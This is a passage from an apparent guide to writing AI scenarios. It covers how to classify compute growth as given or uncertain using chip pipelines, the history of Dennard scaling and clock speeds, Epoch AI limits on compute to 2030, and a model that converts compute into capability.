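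Assumptions that everyone involved shares are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues describe them as judgements that have "ossified into 'facts'" and consider them the most likely source of serious disruption. Finding a plan's assumptions takes people who know the organisation well, but outsiders may be better at imagining what could overturn them. The Army project fell short here because all of its experts were based at RAND, although almost half were serving officers. Dewar suggests showing newcomers the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Newcomers often add something obvious that the planners had missed. The health department consulted widely and asked whether its scenarios were credible and complete. But all three scenarios shared the same baseline, so an interviewee who doubted it would have had to challenge the whole exercise.

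The method is also less useful for a plan that does not yet have to fit a budget. When Dewar and colleagues applied it to an Army wish list drawn up without regard to cost, the list covered almost any future and the assumptions they found were too general to be useful. A scenario set has no budget either, so a team will usually learn more by testing the set together with a particular policy, such as how many radiologists to train. A policy forces a choice between uses of the same money.

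### Whether it helps

The evidence that assumption-based planning works is thin. Dewar and colleagues accepted that nobody could prove its value in the short term. They proposed to judge it by whether planners found it useful and called it a success by that standard, but they were assessing their own method.

Dewar's book describes a manufacturer that, in its plans in late 2000, took for granted that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar writes that the company was neither fully prepared nor entirely surprised. Finding the assumption evidently did little to protect the company without a hedge already in place.

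Research on related techniques is a little more independent. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies had made little effort to measure whether such techniques, including the key assumptions check, improved their analysis. The experiments they reviewed gave mixed results. Testing hypotheses in a structured way markedly improved accuracy in one of two trials with military analysts and had little effect in the other. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in their existing view. In two other experiments, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate, although intelligence agencies do not use scenarios to predict.

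Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of intelligence papers. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the rest. This finding is the most relevant to scenario writers, but it does not establish that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts who already tend to consider many outcomes may be more likely to use the techniques.

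## Deciding whether compute growth is a given or an uncertainty

After finding a premise about compute, a team still has to decide whether to assume the same compute growth in every scenario or vary it between them. The team can use Pierre Wack's distinction between predetermined elements and critical uncertainties, from his two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, to decide.

### What Wack meant by predetermined

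Before the oil crisis of 1973, Wack's team reasoned about oil much as he did about monsoon rain that had already fallen on the upper Ganges. They asked how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend, and found no country with both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the money. The oil companies' plans depended on Saudi Arabia pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the Saudi government would have earned more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. Other fuels could not fill the gap before the 1980s, even with a wartime crash programme. The team found only two things that could still delay the shortage, a new oil region on the scale of the Middle East whose owners needed the money or customers seizing the producing countries, and ruled out both.

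Wack concluded that a sharp rise in prices was certain, but he did not know its size or date. His 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. He called an element predetermined if its causes were already in place and nobody could respond in time to stop it. A long, steady trend did not meet that standard.

### A pipeline test for compute

The compute growth closest to a given is what chip orders and half-built data centres will supply. The answers to four questions show how much compute is already on order or under construction.

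1. Has someone already ordered the capacity, financed it or started to build it? A manufacturer's roadmap of future chips does not count, and a press release counts for little.
2. How long are the lead times? If a factory takes two years to build, nobody can add its output next spring.
3. Who could still cancel, and what would it cost them?
4. What share of the scenarios' period does the pipeline cover?

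Orders for AI chips were very high in late 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. It also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

Nvidia has also made purchase commitments to its suppliers, which bind it in a way that a sales forecast does not. Jeong (2026), reporting for the Korean news agency Yonhap, put these commitments at $279 billion in August, mostly in long-term contracts for memory chips. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put them at $390 billion by November, and at $540 billion for suppliers and customers together. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion in the October quarter. If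 all $390 billion pays for components and sales grow by 75% a year, the commitments cover production until about the summer of 2028.

Lead times suggest a similar date. The Taiwanese company Kinsus makes the substrates that connect chips to circuit boards. Under an agreement that Nvidia announced in November, it will start production on new lines in the second half of 2027 and aims to have all the extra capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Data centres have shorter lead times. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build even gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, so a site that opens in 2029 may not even have a plot of land yet. The public record of construction is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

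Those who could still cancel are mainly the cloud companies and AI developers that buy the chips, and their lenders. If they postponed their purchases in 2027, Nvidia would still have to pay for the memory. It would probably cut its prices rather than waste the parts, so chips might keep arriving for a while after demand weakened. Share prices are weak evidence of chip demand. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 36% in a month around the resignation of its chief executive (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), yet the company raised its sales forecast at the end of that month.

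For a scenario set that runs from December 2026 to the end of 2030, the pipeline covers roughly two of the four years, but a much smaller share of the compute because chip sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales double every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that this growth continues until the end of 2028 and that nobody retires an old chip.

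| Sales of AI chips in 2029 and 2030 | World stock of AI computing power at the end of 2030 (end of 2026 = 1) |
|---|---|
| **Keep growing 2.5-fold a year** | 39 |
| **Stay at the level of 2028** | 14 |
| **Stop completely** | 6 |

In the first row, 84% of the computing power in use at the end of 2030 comes from chips sold in 2029 and 2030, and hardly anyone has ordered those yet. Even in the last row, the world has six times as much compute as in 2026. So a set of scenarios that ends in 2028 can treat growth as given, while a set that ends in 2030 can assume only the sixfold increase, and even that depends on deliveries going to plan.

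### Fixing growth or varying it

A team that holds compute growth fixed has fewer combinations and gets a set of scenarios that people can use. Wack opened his second article with a futurist who had shown him six scenarios. When pressed, Wack told him the result was "impenetrable". He also thought the six scenarios his own team gave Shell in 1972 were far too many.

The trend also continued as research moved from recognising images to playing games and then to language. Lohn and Musser (2022) pointed out in *AI and Compute* that developers kept using more compute for their largest models throughout these changes. The failure of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI would not by itself end the buildout, since the three used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. For a department mainly concerned with, say, how to regulate AI in schools, the exact number of chips in 2030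 may hardly matter.

The argument for varying compute growth across scenarios is that a shared assumption can make all of them wrong. If all five scenarios in a set assume the same supply of chips and there is a shortfall, a department that tested its policy against all five will have had no warning. A long record of steady growth does little to reduce this risk. Before 1973, the oil industry had grown more steadily than any other major industry. Wack reproduced a 1978 forecast of world oil demand by a company that spent more than most on studying the future. By 1984, actual demand was far outside the forecast range.

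Prices can also change the trend in compute growth before anyone cancels an order. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* treats it as predetermined that when demand shoots up, prices rise, which holds back demand and draws in new supply. Shilov reports that rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the year ending January 2028. Spending on chips could then stay on trend while the compute it buys falls below trend.

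For a set that ends in 2030 the second case is stronger, because much of the compute has not yet been ordered and mistakes in planning data centres and electricity are expensive. But a team that varies growth should also work out the cost of preparing for a break that doesn't come. In 1973 Wack's team at Shell did this by adding two "phantom" scenarios, which they believed to be false, in which the oil shock arrived 5 or 15 years late. A new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off, and the team used the scenarios to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. A health department that puts off a cloud contract because it expects cheap spare capacity in 2029 could likewise ask what the delay would cost if compute stayed scarce until 2034.

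### The 2022 forecast that growth could not last

*AI and Compute*, by Lohn and Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how a careful argument against a trend can mislead. It starts from OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. It then extends that trend to see what would stop it.

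The first limit on the trend was cost. At Google's cloud prices, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost at least $1.65 million. If the trend continued, a single model would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of today's economy (about $450 billion) by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

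An estimate based on chip supply gave much the same date. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year, a figure they thought was probably too high. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that point by a year.

Lohn and Musser's third reason for expecting the trend to break was engineering. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, so engineers had to split each model across hundreds, and the traffic between processors slowed the work. Megatron-Turing NLG, announced in 2021, ran on 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that anyone could split such models across many more. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest and suspected that it already had. They advised the US government to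 invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute.

The trend did break, but compute kept growing very fast at a lower rate. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, close to $40 billion a year in late 2026, is less than a tenth of what the trend would have required for a single model two years earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, because their owners used more chips and better ones. At that pace, performance rises about a hundredfold in five years. By June 2025 the largest site in Epoch AI's records had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, so the difficulty of running many chips together had not held companies back for long.

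Lohn and Musser were therefore right about the rate they tested, and they said that growth would probably slow rather than stop. But they concluded from this that further progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and a government that planned on that basis would have expected far too few data centres. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later follow-up, still described demand for the largest models as slowing. By May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

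Wack thought that errors about the future usually come from poor observation, not poor reasoning, and Lohn and Musser's error fits that pattern. Their arithmetic was sound, but they misjudged who would pay. They described a $2 billion training run as within the means of a nation-state, and Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than three weeks. They had also ruled out only one rate of growth, so a wide range of slower rates was still possible. A forecaster using the pipeline test in January 2022 would have been more cautious, treating everything beyond the next two years or so as uncertain, whether growth was going to speed up or slow down.

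### A decision rule and six elements

The team should therefore hold an element fixed until the first year for which more than half of the expected supply is not yet ordered, financed or under construction. From that year on, it should vary the element if a different outcome would change the plan it is testing. Otherwise it can keep the element fixed, as long as it states the growth rate it assumes. Something that nobody can order, such as a scientific result, has no fixed period. A sudden event that could break the supply pipeline needs its own branch.

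The table applies the rule to a set of worldwide scenarios written in December 2026 and ending in 2030. The classifications are judgements, and a team with better information about contracts could move some of the dates.

| Element | Already in place | What could change it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips on order** | Contracts for parts until about mid-2028 | Buyers postpone or cancel | Fixed to the end of 2028, varied afterwards |
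| **Grid connections** | Agreements for sites under construction | Grid operators, planners and local opposition | Fixed for those sites, varied by country for new ones |
| **Capital after 2028** | Very little | Lenders, shareholders and a few large buyers | Critical uncertainty |
| **Algorithmic progress** | Every method that developers already know | Research results, and compute for experiments | Fixed in direction, varied in speed |
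| **Returns to scale** | Results up to the largest models so far | The next large training runs | Critical uncertainty from the start |
| **Taiwan's output** | Dependence on Taiwanese factories until at least 2028 | War, blockade or earthquake | Dependence fixed, interruption in its own branch |

Algorithmic progress is partly a given, because developers keep the methods they have found, but its future rate is uncertain. Lohn and Musser cite a 25-fold fall between 2012 and 2018 in the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning popular. Nothing now in development shows whether the next six years will bring another 25-fold fall or a far larger one, so a team should pick both a slow rate and a fast one.

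It is easy to confuse how much compute developers will have with how much it will improve their models. Existing chip contracts make it very likely that developers will have much more compute in 2028, but they don't determine how much better the resulting models will be. A scenario set can assume the same compute growth through 2028 in every scenario and still include one in which models stop improving in 2027.

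Wack thought that identifying the predetermined elements uncovers the true uncertainties, according to a summary of research on his papers (Futurescreening, 2015). Taiwan shows why it is worth doing this first. Nvidia's new substrates will come from Taoyuan in Taiwan, and its newest systems use chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The agreements that make supply look safe up to 2028 therefore also commit the industry to relying on Taiwan for the same period.

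The dates in the table will age quickly, so the team should update them every year. If in December 2027 Nvidia's contracts for parts still run only to mid-2028, the fixed period will have shrunk from two years to a few months. That would be a sign of a slowdown, and it would probably appear before sales fell.

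## What the end of rising clock speeds teaches about compute roadmaps

For about thirty years, chipmakers shrank the transistors on their processors, and each generation ran at a higher clock speed. Around 2004 clock speeds almost stopped rising, although chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. The industry had published detailed projections of clock speeds and transistor counts, so scenario writers can compare what hundreds of experts expected with what happened.

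### Why smaller transistors did not run hotter

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Transistors, the tiny electrical switches in a processor, give off a little heat whenever they switch, so a chip with more of them, switching faster, should get hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to avoid this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divided all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, k. To test the rule, they built transistors at two sizes, with k = 5, and the small ones behaved much as the rule predicted.

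An appendix to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives the formula behind this result:

power per unit of area = transistors per unit of area × capacitance × clock speed × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge that a transistor and its wiring store per volt. The table applies the formula to a single shrink by a factor of k, first with the voltage falling as Dennard and colleagues proposed, then with the voltage fixed.

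| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Transistors per unit of area** | × k² | × k² |
| **Capacitance per transistor** | ÷ k | ÷ k |
| **Clock speed** | × k | × k |
| **Voltage squared** | ÷ k² | unchanged |
| **Power per transistor** | ÷ k² | unchanged |
| **Power per unit of area** | unchanged | × k² |

Each new generation of chips typically shrank the transistors' dimensions by a factor of 1.4. As long as the voltage fell by the same factor, chipmakers could fit twice as many transistors in the same area, each 40% faster and using half the power, and a square millimetre of chip gave off no more heat than before. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink almost doubles the heat per square millimetre (1.4² = 1.96), and five such shrinks multiply it by nearly 30.

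### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The leakage was too small to matter when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies it by about 100,000.

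Samuel Fuller, who chaired the committee behind that report, and Mark Hill, a member, put the lowest workable threshold voltage at 200 to 300 millivolts in slides with the same title (Fuller and Hill, 2011). The supply voltage has to be at least three times as high, so it cannot go much below 0.8 or 0.9 volts. Leakage began to affect chips' total power by the 90-nanometre generation, which chipmakers were introducing in 2004, and from then on they lowered voltages only very slowly.

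Designers had already made processors hotter than Dennard's rule required by raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved. They did this by splitting the work into smaller steps. The National Research Council cites a comparison, excluding the effect of better transistors, in which Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its older i486 but used 23 times as much power. Chips were also approaching 130 watts, the most that air cooling could handle.

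In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and brought forward its dual-core processors, which have two separate processing units on one chip. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* put the schedule change at 12 to 18 months and linked it to power consumption and to trouble making fast chips at 90 nanometres. An Intel spokesman, Bill Kircos, told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties were not the reason and that dual-core chips had become the better business choice. Both accounts could be true, since a processor that runs very hot is also hard to sell.

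Two cores, each running at half the speed and half the voltage of a single core, can do the same work with a quarter of the power. But a program has to split its work between them, and most programs at the time did one thing after another, so they nearly stopped getting faster. The National Research Council estimated that single-processor performance, measured by clock speed, had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would grow only about twofold per decade afterwards.

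### The clock speeds in the 2001 roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) projected chip technology 15 years ahead. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, showed clock speeds rising from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. IBM's POWER6 processor reached 4.7 GHz in 2007, but the National Research Council suspected that it was an exception. Ordinary desktop processors still ran at about 4 GHz in 2016, roughly a seventh of the projected speed.

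The roadmap's clock table went up to 28.8 GHz, even though its chapter *System Drivers* (2001) identified obstacles to faster clocks. The chapter explained that clock speeds had doubled with each generation partly because designers kept shortening the work done in each step, and that this could not go on, so it projected slower growth. It also calculated that processors designed in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packaging by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the period, and it assumed that processors would have several cores, with the number doubling each generation.

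Kahng also showed a lower variant, "w/o innovation", in which clock speeds doubled only every six years after 2005, but even this was too high in the long run. The experts had a high path and a low path but none in which clock speeds stayed level, and AI scenario writers can easily make the same mistake with compute or capability. The 2007 edition cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year, citing the slowdown that had already happened and the need to limit power.

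The 2001 table was partly a list of targets, so it would be a little unfair to call it a failed forecast. Kahng named "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the roadmap's tensions. The engineers called a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet a "red brick", and the table's later years contained many of them. Readers elsewhere did not always distinguish requirements from predictions. In Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the data for 2001 to 2016 come from the roadmap's 2002 update. A reader who took the whole line for a historical record would have seen clock speeds rising smoothly for years after they had stopped. Anyone who uses a compute curve in an AI scenario should therefore check which parts of it are plans rather than measurements.

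### A plan that helped to make itself true

Moore's law was originally an observation about the most economical number of transistors to put on a chip. That number doubled every one and a half to two years for decades, and the roadmap helped keep up that pace. To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs new printing equipment, masks, chemicals and testing machines at about the same time. A company that makes only masks has little reason to spend heavily on a new generation if the printing equipment will be three years late. The American industry association began the roadmap in 1992, and by 2001 more than 800 people from Asia, Europe and the United States were contributing. According to its executive summary, ITRS (2001), the early editions gave suppliers guidance and researchers clear targets. With a shared date, each company could invest expecting the others to be ready.

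Competition then pushed companies to beat the roadmap's dates. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year earlier than the 1999 roadmap planned. The 2001 edition moved the expected date for transistors with a 25-nanometre gate, the part that turns the current on and off, from about 2013 to 2007. This suggests that the roadmap influenced companies, but they had strong reasons to shrink transistors anyway, so it doesn't show how fast they would have moved without it.

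Leakage grows as the threshold voltage falls because some electrons always have enough energy to cross the barrier in a transistor, and no agreement among companies could change that. Moore's law, by contrast, needed companies to keep paying for new factories. Such a trend can end because it reaches a physical limit, as the rise in clock speeds did, or because the people paying for it stop believing that the others will continue. The growth of AI compute is also vulnerable to a loss of confidence, since developers order chips partly because they expect larger models to be profitable and expect their rivals to build them.

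### One trend stopped and another continued

Moore's law describes growth in transistor counts, but in everyday speech it had come to mean that computers kept getting faster. After 2004, transistor counts rose as before, while single processors barely improved. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is a reasonable account of the period before 2004, but counts kept rising afterwards because chipmakers gave up other things, including rising clock speeds.

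If voltage and clock speed both stay fixed, a shrink multiplies the power per unit of area by k² × 1/k = k, or 1.4 per generation. Giving up faster clocks therefore removed only part of the extra heat. Designers also had to use simpler cores or leave more of the chip switched off at any one time. Fuller and Hill expected power to limit chips with many cores too.

In the same 1974 paper that made the rule famous, Dennard and colleagues had already written that leakage did not scale like everything else, and that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept this. Leakage did not stop the trend until thirty years later. By the mid-1990s, researchers were arguing for chips with several processors, but the National Research Council noted that few people paid attention while single processors were still improving by more than 50% a year. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*,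 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recalled that for three decades designers could count on better technology to rescue their projects.

Ignoring the limit was sensible for much of that time. A company that had switched to parallel chips in 1985 would have lost to rivals whose single processors kept getting faster. Planners needed to know how close the limit was, and by the late 1990s they could have estimated this from the threshold voltage and the tenfold rule. A team that finds a limit on AI compute should likewise estimate when it will be reached, even if the date is uncertain by several years.

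Old expectations also persisted after the trend ended. Fuller and Hill quoted *The Economist*, which wrote in February 2010 that processing power doubled, or its price halved, every 18 months. The statement was defensible for a whole chip but misleading for someone whose program used one core.

### How parallel chips came to matter for AI

In 2011 the National Research Council worried that progress in computing would stall because nobody had found a convincing way to write parallel programs for general use. It was right that the general problem was hard, but neural networks didn't need a general solution. Training a network consists largely of multiplying many numbers at once, which graphics chips already did well because they calculate many points of an image together. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it easier to use these chips for other work. *Diminishing Returns in Machine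 Learning Part 1* reports that switching from ordinary processors to graphics chips made both training and running models several times faster. In 2012 researchers trained the image-recognition model AlexNet on two graphics chips.

People were already buying graphics chips to play games when clock speeds stopped rising. Researchers could no longer wait for ordinary processors to become fast enough, so parallel hardware became the obvious way to train larger networks. A scenario writer in 2005 could have foreseen slower office software and still missed this shift, which was the most important consequence. When a scenario branch has one trend stop, its writer should therefore consider which neglected methods would benefit from the trends that continue.

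### Which AI measures could separate

Scenario writers often treat several measures of AI progress as if they rose together. At least four pairs could come apart.

| Could keep rising | Could slow or stop | Likely mistake in a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Total computing power of AI chips** | Compute used for the largest single training run | Assuming that more data centres always mean larger models |
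| **Arithmetic speed of each chip** | Speed at which chips fetch data from memory | Overstating how many users the chips can serve |
| **Spending on compute** | Compute bought per dollar | Treating a record budget as a record increase in capacity |
| **Scores on tasks a computer can check** | Usefulness in ordinary work | Replacing staff too early |

Of these pairs, the world's stock of chips and the compute used in a single training run most resemble transistor counts and clock speeds. They have already diverged once, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while the stock of chips kept growing. The gap between processors and memory is older, and Fuller and Hill noted that memory in ordinary computers had improved more slowly than processors for many years. A scenario should name the measure it relies on. If a government in the scenario plans to regulate only the largest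 training runs, "compute keeps growing" is too vague, because total compute can grow while those runs do not.

The comparison with clock speeds has limits. Engineers could calculate how much heat a faster processor would produce, but nobody has an equally well-founded formula for whether or where AI scaling laws will end. The heat problem also arose within a few square centimetres of silicon, whereas AI developers can spread their work over more chips and buildings. The limits they face are on electricity, money and construction, which people can ease by spending more or waiting longer.

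Unlike chipmakers, AI developers have no shared 15-year roadmap, so outsiders have fewer published targets to check. However, Nvidia's purchase commitments put far more money behind the next two years than the chip roadmap's table of requirements did. AI developers could also find a way round an obstacle faster, because AI models now do part of the research. Chipmakers had dual-core designs ready soon after clock speeds levelled off, but seven years later most software still could not use many cores well. A scenario in which AI scaling stops therefore needs separate estimates of how long it takes to find another method and how long others take to adopt it.

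## Turning a compute path into a capability path

A team that has chosen a growth rate for compute until 2028 still has to work out what models will be able to do by then. It needs to check that the rate is physically possible and find a way to convert compute into capability.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's published growth rates range from 2.5x to 5x per year. Over four years, the lowest rate multiplies compute by 39 and the highest by 625.

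| What Epoch AI measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| **Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, worldwide** | 2.5-fold |
| **OpenAI's spending on compute** | 3-fold |
| **Computing power of the largest single data centre** | 3.3-fold (doubles every seven months) |
| **Anthropic's spending on compute** | 4-fold |
| **Compute used for the largest training runs, since 2020** | 5-fold |

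The growth rate also depends on the period measured. Quarterly additions to the world's capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's series for total capacity, which starts in 2022 and so includes the surge, shows growth of 3.3-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant and thinks they may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

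Compute usually grows faster than spending because a dollar buys more computing each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, OpenAI's threefold growth in spending buys about four times as much compute, and Anthropic's fourfold growth buys about five times as much. The gain in compute in 2026 was probably smaller, since the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May.

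The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. Single training runs have had even more room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, put a frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity.

Developers can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total. If two developers together hold a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.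 It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

To project capability, a team should use the leading developers' research compute. To estimate how many people can use AI, it should use inference capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### What power, chips and data allow by 2030

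In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power at one site** | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| **Power at linked sites across the US** | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
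| **Chips** | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| **Data** | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| **Latency** | Training steps that must follow one another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training runs because each training step takes a minimum time, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

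The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

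Two years later, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP still looks within reach. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require training compute to grow about threefold a year, well below the fivefold trend.

Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate now seems cautious. Epoch expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts in total in 2030, of which the largest developer might use 8 gigawatts for one training run. By May 2026, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, and OpenAI forecast that it would have more than 10 in 2027. However, some of this capacity is outside the United States, and the companies need much of it to serve customers.

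The chip estimate also holds up. The world had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that stock would reach 50 million a year later. If growth continued at that rate through 2028 and chip sales then stopped, the stock would still reach about 300 million. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could use 10–40% of the supply, or 30–120 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range.

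The supply of training data is harder to check. *AI in 2030* says that human-written text might run out but expects developers to use compute to generate new training data. Whether generated data work as well as human-written text is part of the question of diminishing returns. None of the estimates accounts for a war or another sudden shock to supply, or shows whether anyone will pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

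### Longer lead times

Even if power and chips are available by 2030, they may arrive late. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. They measured lead time from planning a new AI model to releasing it.

| Investment | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| **Under $30 million** | Rented chips | Almost none |
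| **$30 million to $1 billion** | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| **$3 billion** | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| **$10–30 billion** | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| **$30 billion** | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| **$300 billion** | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho also thought investors would be cautious. Few would pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once when the returns are so uncertain. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see whether the resulting product makes money before deciding about the next one, which takes longer when projects are longer.

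Edelman and Ho's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. The five-year delay therefore depends on the waits accumulating from one round of investment to the next. Elsewhere in the article, Edelman and Ho put the added lead time at eight months rather than a year, and they considered four months plausible.

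Spending has sped up so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Lenders have also not waited for proof of returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic would use, under a programme Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages, which depend on equipment deliveries rather than evidence that the models earn money.

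Suppliers made this easier by accepting part of the risk. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors committed to buying them. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that backing, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt. The unbacked lenders also ranked behind the backed lenders for repayment, so the difference in interest overstates the value of Broadcom's backing.

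The construction half of the argument has more support. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 site to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July, and no site to be clearly larger until October 2027. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold over the previous two years. Plans for 2028 were still incomplete, and builders can finish sooner than forecasters expect, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days. A reasonable base path therefore has compute growing fast until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

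### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, convert a compute path into a path for METR's time horizon. In their first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, where A is the efficiency of algorithms and C is training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The second equation describes how research improves algorithms over time:

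dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits progress.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles down once A^β grows as fast as E^λ. At present rates of compute growth, most of the adjustment takes only months. The result is:

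growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

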